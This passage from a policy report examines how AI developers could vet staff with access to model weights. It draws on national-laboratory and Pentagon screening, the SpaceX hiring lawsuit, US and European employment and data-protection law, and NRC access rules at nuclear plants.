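Asking all employees about their families would be slow and intrusive. Just Security recommends tiered screening for technology control plans. Only employees who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities, as Lin would, need a substantive-contacts review under this approach. For the few with access to raw weights or safeguards, the company would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and adapt the guidelines for adjudicating security clearances.

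Reviewing the contacts of only those employees who need it would keep the workload manageable. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 300 of whom need a contacts review, and each review takes an investigator two days. The reviews would take 600 working days, so three investigators could finish them in under a year. Reviewing all 2,000 employees would take them more than five years.

The approach suits weights better than know-how, which may spread to hundreds of people who have had only the lightest check.

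### Foreign researchers at the national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories already vet foreign researchers on a large scale. In fiscal 2025 they employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals and hosted about 1,300 on long research assignments and 1,900 on short visits. These figures are department data cited in a letter from Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, who objected to the numbers (Office of Senator Lee, 2026).

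The Department of Energy's rules, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), treat anyone without US citizenship as a foreign national, including permanent residents, whom export law exempts. People from certain countries face the fullest review. Jefferson Lab (2025) lists these countries as Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

An applicant from one of these countries gives an unbroken work history of up to ten years and lists all their degrees, publications and patents. They also declare any money received in the past seven years from a government on the department's risk list, any service in that government's military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives who work for it. A private company could also ask for most of this information, subject to employment and privacy law.

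The laboratories can then add an indices check, in which other government agencies search their files for the applicant's name. The law reproduced in Syfert's *10 U.S.C. § 6222* describes this check as a review of information from the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, including any evidence of espionage. For work on certain restricted technologies, people from countries on the risk list need a deeper check with intelligence agencies and approval from a senior official.

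The department recommends allowing 45 days for an indices check. Berkeley Lab tells its managers to allow 60 days for people from sensitive countries, and says reviews are taking almost that long. The lab cannot speed them up, so candidates usually get a conditional job offer and wait. The department reviews employees again every two years, and approval at one laboratory doesn't carry over to another.

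Sixty days is about a quarter of the average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, and Lin would be eligible for this review even though she could not get a clearance. But the review is less thorough than a clearance investigation. An indices check can identify someone the agencies already know about, but it adds little if a foreign agent has never attracted their attention.

Congress has gone further for nuclear weapons work, barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose's *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (2024) gave the starting date as 15 April 2025. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual by certifying to Congress that the visit serves the national interest. PolicyRisk's summary of the law also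 lists permanent residents among the exceptions, but the Energy Department's rules describe the ban as covering any citizen of the four countries.

The *GATE Act of 2025*, a bill (Office of Representative Harrigan, 2026), would extend restrictions on the same four nationalities to the national laboratories generally. The department objected to an earlier proposal for a wider ban, saying it would significantly affect the laboratories. More than 8,000 of their roughly 40,000 foreign users in fiscal 2023 were Chinese or Russian citizens, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

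### The Pentagon's review of funded professors

The Pentagon funds university research that scientists can normally publish. It reviews the professors who lead the projects mainly by comparing their disclosures with public and commercial information, which is closer to what a private company can do.

The Defense Department's criteria (Department of War, 2026) cover talent recruitment programmes, foreign funding, patents and ties to listed organisations. Most apply to the previous five years. The department cannot fund a professor who is currently in a "malign" talent programme, such as one that requires secrecy or the unauthorised transfer of research. Lesser concerns call for safeguards. A co-author in China is not sufficient reason to refuse funding, and graduate study does not count as an affiliation with a foreign institution.

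If Lin applied to lead a project, her studies in Beijing would therefore not count against her. Her state scholarship probably would, because it ended four years ago, and the Pentagon would ask for safeguards. A year later the scholarship would fall outside the five-year period, although her loyalties would not have changed.

These criteria are reasonably clear, but the Pentagon has had too few people to apply them. Its inspector general reported in May 2025 that two overseers were not enough for more than 27,000 research awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). To review every award once a year, each overseer would have had to check about 54 per working day. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and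 DARPA, a military research agency, had also skipped required annual checks for banned talent programmes.

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered officials to find automated tools for vetting and monitoring researchers. It also added to their workload by requiring yearly spot checks on every award that has safeguards and at least 25% of the others, according to AIP. With 27,000 awards, that comes to at least 6,750 checks a year.

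Software can quickly compare thousands of disclosures with lists of banned organisations, but it makes mistakes. A House committee used AI tools to help prepare a report on Pentagon-funded work with China. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, and that essay had no American authors or federal funding. The report also described a Chinese author's paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited work that the US military had paid for.

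People who read the papers can correct such errors, if there are enough of them with the right skills. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst and Chinese linguist, told C4ISRNET that the Pentagon still needs more staff who understand the language, the culture and the details of research rules. An AI developer would need the same expertise to interpret Lin's scholarship contract or her brother's job title, and would not get it by buying screening software.

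### Pressure on relatives

In their letter, Cotton and Lee argue that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to help the country's intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Chinese courts have little power over a researcher in California, but the government can more easily apply pressure through relatives in China. Officials could threaten to have the researcher's brother fired, or visit her parents and ask about her work. It is unclear how often this happens to AI researchers, since those who give in have good reason to keep quiet.

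Asking whether relatives work for the government identifies only some of the people at risk. A retired parent who depends on a state pension may be just as exposed to pressure. Changing citizenship doesn't remove that pressure. If Lin became a US citizen, her parents would still be in China, but the national laboratories would no longer review her as a foreign national.

The pressure may also begin years after a researcher is hired. A developer can prepare by making it safe for employees to report it. The State Department's sample non-disclosure agreement requires employees to report unauthorised requests for protected data, but an employee may hide an approach if they expect to lose their job over it. The developer could promise to keep them on full pay, move them to less sensitive work for a time and help them contact the FBI. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights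 would also protect employees, because someone under pressure could not hand over the weights alone.

### The China Initiative and the case for judging conduct

From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and related crimes. About 30% of its 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, according to C4ISRNET. In many of these cases, the rules had not required disclosure, or the alleged partners or funding did not exist. Prosecutors later dropped most of the charges against academics. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He warned that AI systems trained on citation and affiliation records could repeat these mistakes.

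Cases at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, provide some evidence on whether such reviews treat groups differently. Of NIH's 657 allegations of improper foreign influence up to November 2024, 570 concerned China, and most of the researchers it reviewed identified as Asian. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a finding of a serious violation, and concluded that the data showed no sign of discrimination in the outcomes.

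That is reassuring about how the NIH decided cases, but not about how it chose whom to investigate. Suppose 10% of researchers in every group break the rules. If officials investigate 500 Asian researchers and 100 others, they will find 50 violations in the first group and ten in the second, a rate of 10% in both, even though they scrutinized Asian researchers far more. The NIH says the high number of Asian researchers among its cases is unsurprising because China's recruiters target them, and that may well explain some of the gap. The other four agencies GAO examined lacked usable data on race, so they could not run even this limited check.

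Just Security argues that a researcher's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome in most cases, which seems better than relying on nationality. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted in a China Initiative case, had lied to investigators about taking part in a Chinese talent programme, but a rule about foreign nationals would have missed him because he was American. A list of risky countries can miss people too. Jefferson Lab's list does not include Saudi Arabia, so Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, would not have had to fill in the lab's longer questionnaire just because he was Saudi.

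Judging people by their ties can become a nationality test, because almost everyone who grew up in China has relatives and friends there. A developer can reduce this risk by giving little weight to ordinary family contact and more to paid positions, undeclared companies and false answers. It should also ask Americans in the same roles the same questions.

The developer would have to repeat those questions, because Ding did not yet have either of his Chinese companies when Google hired him in 2019. Under the national laboratories' two-year cycle, Google would have asked him again in 2021 and 2023, and he began copying files between those dates.

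## The SpaceX lawsuit and the laws on what an employer may ask

In August 2023 the US Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and asylees, people the United States has granted protection from persecution. SpaceX had told applicants that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department said export law contains no such rule. An AI developer that restricts sensitive jobs by nationality could face the same accusation.

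### The case against SpaceX

In June 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that US law "requires at least a green card to be hired at SpaceX", because rockets are advanced weapons technology. A green card proves permanent residence, which refugees and asylees don't need for export-controlled work.

According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, SpaceX made the same mistake in at least 14 job advertisements and other recruiting messages between September 2018 and May 2022. Recruiters allegedly rejected asylees, including one with more than nine years of relevant engineering experience, as "ITAR ineligible". SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in that period. Only one had identified as an asylee in the application, and none had identified as a refugee. The company hired the asylee about four months after learning it was under investigation.

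SpaceX denied discriminating against anyone. Its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) said that the company had hired hundreds of noncitizens, including some who needed special government permission. It also said that only about 1% of applications led to a job, and that many applicants who called themselves refugees or asylees were neither.

Tough competition for jobs probably doesn't explain the numbers. At the company's Texas launch site, about 170 of 72,000 applications came from self-declared refugees and asylees. If their share was the same across SpaceX and they did as well as other applicants, the company would have hired about 24 of them. Even if half had misstated their status, it would have hired about 12. This is a rough estimate, because the Texas site may be unusual and the applicants' qualifications may have differed.

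No judge weighed this evidence. The department had brought the case before one of its own administrative judges. SpaceX asked a federal court in Texas to stop the case on constitutional grounds, and the court halted it in November 2023. The court found that SpaceX would probably succeed in arguing that the judge's appointment was invalid, because the Attorney General could not review such judges' decisions, according to the extract in LexisNexis' *Judge* (2023). It thought the company's claim to a jury trial was unlikely to succeed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*.

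The department withdrew the case in February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office with Musk as a senior adviser. *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025), from the office that runs these hearings (OCAHO), gives no reason for the withdrawal. The department cannot bring the same claims again. The Texas court then closed SpaceX's own lawsuit because the case it sought to stop had ended.

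So nobody has decided whether SpaceX broke the law, and there is no final ruling on how the department appoints these judges. In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the same system of judges in a case about Walmart, but that case concerned how hard the judges are to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Can Probe Walmart Inc. Workplace Immigration Violations* (2025).

The Justice Department still enforces the law it used against SpaceX. In March 2026 it closed an investigation into a Miami manufacturer that had agreed to correct its description of who can see export-controlled technology, according to the department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026*. The department has also pursued companies for favouring foreign workers, including one that it said had used an AI tool to write a job advertisement open only to people with certain visas.

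OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million in August 2026 to settle allegations that it discriminated against US workers (Chowdhury, 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ visa hiring discrimination case*). The allegations concerned the recruitment process a company must complete before sponsoring a foreign employee for permanent residence. A developer can therefore face discrimination claims for preferring foreign staff as well as for excluding them.

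### Citizenship and national origin

The law in the SpaceX case is the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA), which forbids employers to refuse to hire certain people, or fire them, because of their citizenship status. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* lists those it protects, mainly citizens, permanent residents, refugees and asylees. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The law doesn't protect people on temporary work visas from this kind of discrimination.

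The INA would therefore let a developer reject Dr Lin, the imaginary Chinese researcher, because she is on a visa. It probably would not have let OpenAI reject Abdulrahman Alfozan for not being a citizen, since he had been a permanent resident for only about five years when he joined. In 2023 the fine for a first violation was at most $4,465 per person, but a judge could also order the company to hire the people it had rejected and pay their lost wages.

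An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This exception covers jobs for which the government requires a security clearance, but not a company's own decision to let only citizens handle its model weights. An employer may also choose a citizen over an equally qualified foreign candidate.

Export law doesn't justify discrimination in hiring, because it controls access to technology and has no hiring rules. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) allows an employer to ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status if the job involves controlled technology. The employer should keep this request separate from Form I-9, which records that a new employee has permission to work. Employees can choose which accepted documents to show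 for that form, and it is illegal to demand a particular one because of someone's nationality. According to the National Law Review, General Motors had to separate the two processes and stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports. A developer that checks new employees' identities in person should ask everyone for the same proof and keep that check separate from the form.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects more people, including visa holders like Lin. It forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. Under Title VII, a company may treat citizens and noncitizens differently, but not as a cover for excluding people of Chinese origin. If it rejected Lin but hired an equally qualified Canadian on the same kind of visa, she could argue that it rejected her because of her national origin.

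Even a question asked of everyone can cause problems under Title VII. A rule against hiring anyone with parents in China would exclude mostly people of Chinese origin, so the company would have to show that the rule was job-related and necessary for the business. It would have a better chance of defending a review of paid positions and undeclared companies abroad, limited to staff who can access the model weights.

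Title VII has a narrow national-security exception. An employer may turn away someone who has not met a security requirement for the job if the requirement is part of a programme under a federal statute or executive order. This covers a clearance for classified work, but not a developer's private vetting scheme for unclassified weights, even if the scheme closely copies the government's.

### Background reports and lie detectors

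The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report on someone from an outside agency. The Act covers criminal and employment histories as well as credit. The employer must tell the person in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get their written permission. If the employer then wants to reject them because of the report, it must first send them a copy and give them a reasonable time to dispute it. Employers often allow five working days.

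These steps add about a week to a doubtful case and almost no time to other cases. The act also permits continuous vetting if the employee's original permission covers later reports. An employer doesn't need permission to hire outside investigators to look into suspected misconduct, but it must give the employee a summary if it then punishes them. Google could therefore have brought in investigators without warning Linwei Ding.

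The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from even suggesting that an applicant or employee take a lie detector test, so a developer can't use one in hiring or in routine checks afterwards. Federal agencies may test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors, but this doesn't help a company vet its commercial teams.

A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects them. The employee can refuse, and the employer needs other evidence before it can fire them. California law also forbids employers from making a polygraph a condition of keeping a job.

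The ban probably does little to weaken developers' security, because a polygraph used for routine screening flags far more innocent people than spies. A polygraph is more informative when there is already good reason to suspect someone, which is roughly when the act allows one.

### California's rules on outside investigators

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds to the federal rules. The act covers reports by outside agencies on a person's character, reputation or way of life, and in practice it covers most ordinary background checks. As Just Security explains, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation and let them request a copy of the report.

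Applicants can have a copy of the report even if they get the job, and the employer must send it within three business days of receiving the report. Agencies generally cannot report convictions more than seven years old, although federal law has no such limit. A violation can cost the employer $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater.

Continuous vetting takes more work under ICRAA than a single check before hiring. Employment lawyers commonly read the act as requiring a new disclosure and authorisation for every report. A developer that bought monthly reports on 300 employees would need 3,600 authorisations a year. Software could collect most of them, but the company would have to decide what to do about an employee who stopped signing.

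Lyons (2026) made a more serious complaint in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He told senators that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because it lets candidates see the report, and a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A planted agent who read the report would learn which parts of their story had failed, and the foreign service could prepare the next applicant better.

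Lyons asked Congress to give technology companies federal authority to carry out these checks, overriding (or "preempting") conflicting state laws. Just Security suggests a narrower preemption that would override only the procedural rules that cause the problem, and only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. Other employees would keep all their rights under ICRAA.

Lyons gave no example of a company that had abandoned a check because of ICRAA, and the law restricts employers less than his testimony implies. A developer's own staff can research a candidate and keep their assessment private, though they must usually hand over copies of any public records they collect, such as court judgments. An employer doesn't need to give notice or get consent when it orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. Agencies can also withhold the names of people they interviewed.

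The law is still an obstacle for a company without its own investigators. Few developers have staff who can read Chinese company registers or judge a scholarship contract, so the obvious solution is to hire a specialist firm. ICRAA would then give the candidate a right to the firm's report. A large developer could recruit the specialists instead, but it would have to fill more security jobs before it could vet anyone this way.

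### The case for letting people see their reports

Investigators make mistakes, and the person under investigation is often the only one who can spot them. For example, a search might find that a director of a military supplier in Wuhan has the same name as Lin. She can show that this is a different person if she sees the report, but otherwise she loses the job without knowing why, and the firm may repeat the mistake to the next developer that asks about her.

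Even the US government's clearance system makes such errors, and contractors' employees can contest being refused a clearance. It would be odd to give less protection to people applying for jobs that involve no classified information.

Letting candidates see the report also helps them detect profiling. If an investigator marked a candidate down for phoning her parents, she can use the report as evidence for a discrimination claim. If the company keeps the report secret, she may never suspect that her family counted against her. The China Initiative gave researchers good reason to want this protection.

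Delaying disclosure would address Lyons's concern better than removing the right to it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already lets federal agencies postpone disclosure during a national security investigation if a senior official explains in writing why disclosure would do harm. The person normally receives the report once the investigation is over, with any classified information removed. Congress could allow a similar delay for the few employees who can copy weights or switch off safeguards. It could also require the developer to tell a rejected candidate the main concern and consider their answer. An agent would still learn something from hearing the main concern, but much less than from the full report.

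### London, Paris and Zurich

The main difference in Britain and the European Union is that data protection law applies to nearly all personal information an employer holds about its staff, whereas the American reporting laws depend mainly on who prepares a report. A developer therefore can't avoid European law by using in-house investigators. It needs a legal justification for each kind of check and may collect only what is necessary. Consent is rarely a sufficient justification, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse a prospective employer.

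Employees and applicants can ask for the data an employer holds on them, which can include a private counterintelligence assessment, and the employer must normally reply within a month. In Britain an employer may withhold information if releasing it would hinder the prevention or detection of crime, but must justify this in each case. Any British employer can request a basic criminal records check. In France, questions to applicants must have a direct and necessary link to the job, and employers must consult staff representatives before introducing monitoring. Switzerland is outside the EU but has similar data protection rules, and its employment law limits employers to information that bears on a person's suitability or is needed to carry out the contract.

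A developer whose engineers in San Francisco and Zurich can access the same weights therefore has to design its checks for each country rather than send both offices the same questionnaire. Otherwise, it has to limit what staff can access from an office where it can't vet them as closely.

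## Access rules at US nuclear power plants

The companies that run American nuclear power plants vet their own workers, most of whom don't need a security clearance. Federal rules specify the checks, and a federal statute gives the companies access to FBI criminal records. The work is sensitive but mostly unclassified, which makes these plants a useful comparison for AI developers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants. Each has a guarded protected area and, inside it, vital areas that house the equipment most important for safety. Anyone who wants to enter these areas without an escort needs access authorization under the regulation 10 CFR 73.56. The regulation also covers people who could affect the plant's safety or security by computer, even remotely, according to eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The plant must have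 "high assurance" that all these people are trustworthy and reliable.

### From consent form to decision

An applicant signs a consent form and fills in a personal history. They can withdraw consent at any time, but this ends the application, and other plants can see the withdrawal. A false answer is sufficient reason to refuse access.

The plant, or a screening firm it hires, confirms the applicant's identity and checks that the social security number they gave is theirs. It then asks about their work over the past three years. It contacts every employer from the latest year, but only the main employer in each month for the two years before that. If an employer doesn't reply within three business days, the plant notes this and finds another source.

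This rule keeps one slow employer from holding up a case, but the substitute source, which can be a co-worker or even a pay stub, may provide much less information. Many former employers confirm only the dates of a job because they fear being sued if they discuss the person's performance, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010).

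Investigators also review the applicant's full credit history and talk to references, who can't be close relatives or live with the applicant. A psychologist or psychiatrist then gives a standard personality test. They interview anyone whose scores cause concern, and everyone applying for the most critical jobs. Unlike the polygraph, this gives people with worrying scores a second assessment, although it is unclear how accurate that assessment is.

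A reviewing official who works for the plant makes the final decision. The official can refuse someone as soon as disqualifying information turns up but can't approve a new applicant until all the checks are complete, so new applicants can't get anything like an interim clearance.

An applicant who is refused access can learn the reasons, provide more information and ask for an independent review by the company's management. They can also ask for the information behind the refusal, with sources' names removed. Nuclear plants therefore already run some of the risk that Tom Lyons described to the Senate, which is that a foreign agent could learn from the report.

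### Fingerprints and drug tests

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.57, requires fingerprint checks. The plant sends the prints to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI and returns the results. The plant can do this because Congress authorized it in a statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*. The government also checks people with access against its terrorist watchlist.

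Part 26, the NRC's fitness-for-duty rules, covers drug and alcohol testing and limits working hours to prevent fatigue. Applicants take a test before they get access, and each year a plant carries out enough random tests to cover half its workforce. Contractors' staff test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). About 25% to 30% of violations are attempts to cheat on a test, often with synthetic urine.

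Every quarter, plants also test the laboratories by sending them at least ten samples with known contents, disguised as samples from workers. These tests have revealed that some laboratories missed drugs because staff ignored procedures or used badly mixed chemicals.

An AI developer could test how well its screening firm detects lies by having a volunteer submit an application that includes a false degree or leaves out a job. An employer can't run this kind of test with real spies.

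### Observation by colleagues

After someone gets access, much of the monitoring depends on the people they work with. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour, passes an exam on it and takes refresher training every year. They must report any concerns about colleagues, and these reports go to the reviewing official. If the official has reason to doubt someone's reliability, the official must suspend or end that person's access while investigating.

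Workers must also report their own arrests and criminal charges, and the reviewing official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives. Supervisors review each worker once a year, and plants repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in critical jobs, such as reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and those who approve access, plants repeat these checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five years.

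Managers must also approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, and remove anyone who no longer needs to go in.

In many of the Defense Department thefts that Jaros and colleagues studied, someone had noticed warning signs, which gives some support for relying on coworkers. But noticing only helps if people recognise what they have seen and report it.

### Moving between plants

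Reactors shut down periodically for refuelling and major maintenance. During these outages a plant may need hundreds of extra workers for a few weeks, and many of them then move to an outage at another plant. If every plant vetted them from scratch, they would spend much of the year waiting for approval.

US nuclear plants share worker records through a database called the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). It went live in 1989, and by 2010 it held records on more than 400,000 workers and served all 104 reactors then operating in the United States, according to *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010) by AREVA, which ran the system at the time. Plants can use it to see a worker's confirmed background checks, fitness-for-duty information, training and radiation doses.

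PADS may no longer cover every plant. Rennhack (2022) wrote in *FFD...PAD*, a post on a forum for nuclear workers, that two large operators, Entergy and NextEra, did not use it. The federal rule doesn't depend on any particular database. It lets a plant accept another plant's checks if they meet the same standard, and requires plants to share information about refusals if the applicant has consented.

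How thoroughly a plant must vet a returning worker depends on how long ago their last access ended. The table covers workers whose access ended on good terms.

| Time since last access | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Get consent, update the personal history and confirm identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the background checks, but it can finish checking recent employment up to five business days after restoring access |
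| More than one year but less than three | Update the background checks, including employment since the last access, and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Start again |

If a welder finishes work on an outage at a plant in Pennsylvania on 1 April and applies to a plant in Maryland on 20 April, the Maryland plant doesn't have to call past employers or arrange another psychological test. But if the Pennsylvania plant had refused the welder access, the Maryland plant couldn't let them in, even with an escort, until they had completed the whole process for new applicants.

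The rule sets no deadline for decisions on new applicants. But the information a plant collects is valid for only 30 days, so the plant has good reason to finish within about a month. Day & Zimmermann's *Trusted Security Screening Services for the Nuclear Market* advertises more than 10,000 investigations a year for nuclear utilities, and says the firm submits 94% of access requests before the worker needs a badge. These figures are the vendor's own and don't show how long the investigations took. The share of applicants that plants refuse is also unclear.

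A month would still be much shorter than the 197 days that contractors' employees wait on average for a Secret clearance. Screening is probably faster partly because plants ask for less information, requiring only three years of employment history. A plant can also hire another screening firm when it gets busy, whereas a defence contractor has to wait in the government's queue.

People without authorization can usually enter the protected area if a vetted worker escorts them. This works well for a specialist who comes to repair one pump and leaves the next day, but it is less practical for someone who will stay for months, because the escort can do little other work.

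### Workers from other countries

The rule doesn't require citizenship. A plant must verify the immigration status that a foreign worker claims, as the NRC reminded plants in a February 2026 notice. If a government database shows that someone isn't eligible for employment in the United States, but they are allowed to do business there, the plant can rely on other evidence.

If an applicant has less than seven years of credit history in the United States, the plant must try to get financial information from the other countries where they have lived. It has to record its attempts, but they don't have to succeed.

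Dr Lin, the imaginary Chinese researcher, could therefore qualify. She has worked in California for four years, so a plant could complete the required employment checks without contacting anyone in China. It might also learn nothing about her brother's government job, because the rule doesn't specifically require questions about foreign contacts. In 2010, the Inspector General's office noted that applicants didn't have to disclose foreign travel.

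### Changes proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of its security rules, following an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. It later gave the public more time to comment. The proposal had apparently not taken effect by late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule. That rule was the NRC's first major change to reactor regulations under the order, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026).

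The basic process would remain, but some checks would become less frequent or disappear. Plants would still examine an applicant's credit history but would no longer have to recheck it. The NRC says these repeat checks add little and that criminal records and observation by colleagues reveal problems better. This fits Jaros and colleagues' finding that most of the thieves they studied had shown no financial warning signs.

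A supervisor who sees a worker often enough to form a sound opinion would no longer have to carry out the annual review. Random drug testing would fall from 50% to 25% a year for most of the plants' own employees, but stay at 50% for operators, guards and other critical staff. Plants could also join Rap Back, an FBI service that sends an alert when someone whose fingerprints are on file is arrested. This limited form of continuous vetting would let them do fewer repeat criminal checks.

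Under another change, companies building a reactor could escort construction workers instead of putting them through a drug-testing programme. The NRC had already allowed this at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Owners of some reactors could also drop the psychological assessment if they showed that an attack couldn't cause a serious accident even with nobody there to stop it.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers guards, barriers and computer security, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to save owners money and that plants would become easier to attack. The savings on vetting are easier to defend than some of the others, because several of the checks it would drop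 seem to find little. But the NRC would rely more on workers to observe their colleagues, which has failed before.

The NRC is also cutting back its own inspections. In April it approved a plan to retire eight of its 11 security inspection procedures, including those for access authorization and fitness for duty, and move their most important parts into two new ones. Inspections would take 149 to 170 hours a year instead of 287, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

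### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley, an American, worked as a labourer at six nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. He had spent 76 weeks at the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, and between two and four weeks at each of the others. He could enter without an escort, but he had no access to computer systems or protected security information. There is no public evidence that he damaged a plant.

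The background checks may have had little to find. NRC managers told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that nothing indicated he had become radical before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening* dates his alleged radicalisation to 2006 and reports that he passed a check as late as 2008. If so, the 2008 check missed his radicalisation, but employment and credit records wouldn't normally show it.

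His colleagues knew more, because Mobley had told them that they were brothers in the union but should "look out" if a holy war came. He had also visited unusual websites on his own computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. Someone who had known him since 2002 knew about the websites, but this emerged only when the industry investigated after his arrest. Inspectors told the auditors that behavioural observation training essentially covered recognising drug and alcohol abuse, which may explain why nobody reported him.

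Broader training might have helped, but it would need careful limits. The auditors also listed Mobley's belief that Islam was the only true faith. Many peaceful people believe the same about their own religion, and encouraging staff to report piety would overwhelm the reviewing official with useless tips and invite discrimination. The remark about holy war was different because it suggested that he might harm his colleagues. An AI developer would do better to ask staff to report conduct, such as a colleague copying files they don't need or hiding a second job.

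### Sabotage at Doel

In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage was outside the nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation, but the reactor stayed out of service for more than four months. Investigators suspected an insider but years later had not publicly identified anyone.

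Belgium also screens its nuclear workers, so the saboteur had probably passed a check. Vetting didn't prevent the sabotage, and the records of who was in the building didn't show who was responsible. Requiring people to work in pairs near the turbine would have made the sabotage harder to carry out unnoticed. The automatic shutdown limited the consequences and didn't depend on anyone having judged the saboteur correctly.

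### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could adopt much of the nuclear procedure without waiting for the government. It could appoint a reviewing official, let refused applicants appeal and require staff to report their own arrests. Approving access lists every 31 days would be particularly easy. A manager could check the names of 200 engineers with access to model weights in an afternoon and remove those who had changed projects.

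Sharing vetting results between companies would be harder. Nuclear plant operators share a strong interest in safety because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. AI developers compete for the same researchers and might not want rivals to know who holds their most sensitive jobs. A shared database would also be a good target for a foreign intelligence service, as the theft of the government's vetting files showed. Laws on background reports, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would probably apply to whoever ran the database.

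Companies would also need a common standard before they could trust each other's vetting decisions. The NRC sets one for nuclear plants and sends inspectors to check that plants follow it, and finance has regulators and shared records. A private scheme such as the SenL tiers could provide a standard for AI developers, but no regulator would inspect the developers' vetting. They could hire outside auditors, though a company that pays its auditor can ignore or replace it.

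Only Congress could give AI developers access to FBI fingerprint checks. Developers can buy commercial searches of court records, but these can miss convictions in places the search firm didn't check. Fingerprints would also expose someone using another person's name if their own prints were already on file. FBI checks would probably help less against spies, as the Google and OpenAI cases suggest. Psychological testing would also be difficult to copy. A federal rule requires nuclear plants to do it, whereas disability law would restrict a developer that chose to do it.

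Duties in nuclear jobs also change less than in AI jobs. A welder does similar work at every plant, so the industry can decide in advance which checks that job needs. An AI researcher may move from testing a model to training one within months. An AI developer would therefore have to base its checks on what someone can access rather than on their job title, and repeat them when that access grows.

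Escorts work well at a nuclear plant because most sabotage requires being there in person, and a colleague can see someone reach for the wrong valve. At an AI developer, an escort would need expertise similar to the engineer's to recognise a command that copied the model weights. The escort also couldn't stop the engineer from leaving with knowledge of a training method. Requiring a second engineer to approve each copy of the weights would be more practical than having someone watch all day.

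Theft is also harder to notice than most sabotage. The operators at Doel knew something was wrong when the turbine failed, but a developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, because it still has the originals. No automatic shutdown can limit the damage once the copy is outside the developer's control.

Another difference is that nuclear plants must prepare mainly for non-state attackers, such as terrorists, rather than foreign governments, according to the NRC. Checks for recent crimes, debts, drug use and psychological problems can help identify violent or unreliable workers. But a trained agent with a clean record could pass them all, so an AI developer would also have to ask about foreign ties. Even observation by colleagues might not have exposed Ding, because the colleague who knew he was away was scanning his badge for him.

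## Fingerprints and employment records in finance

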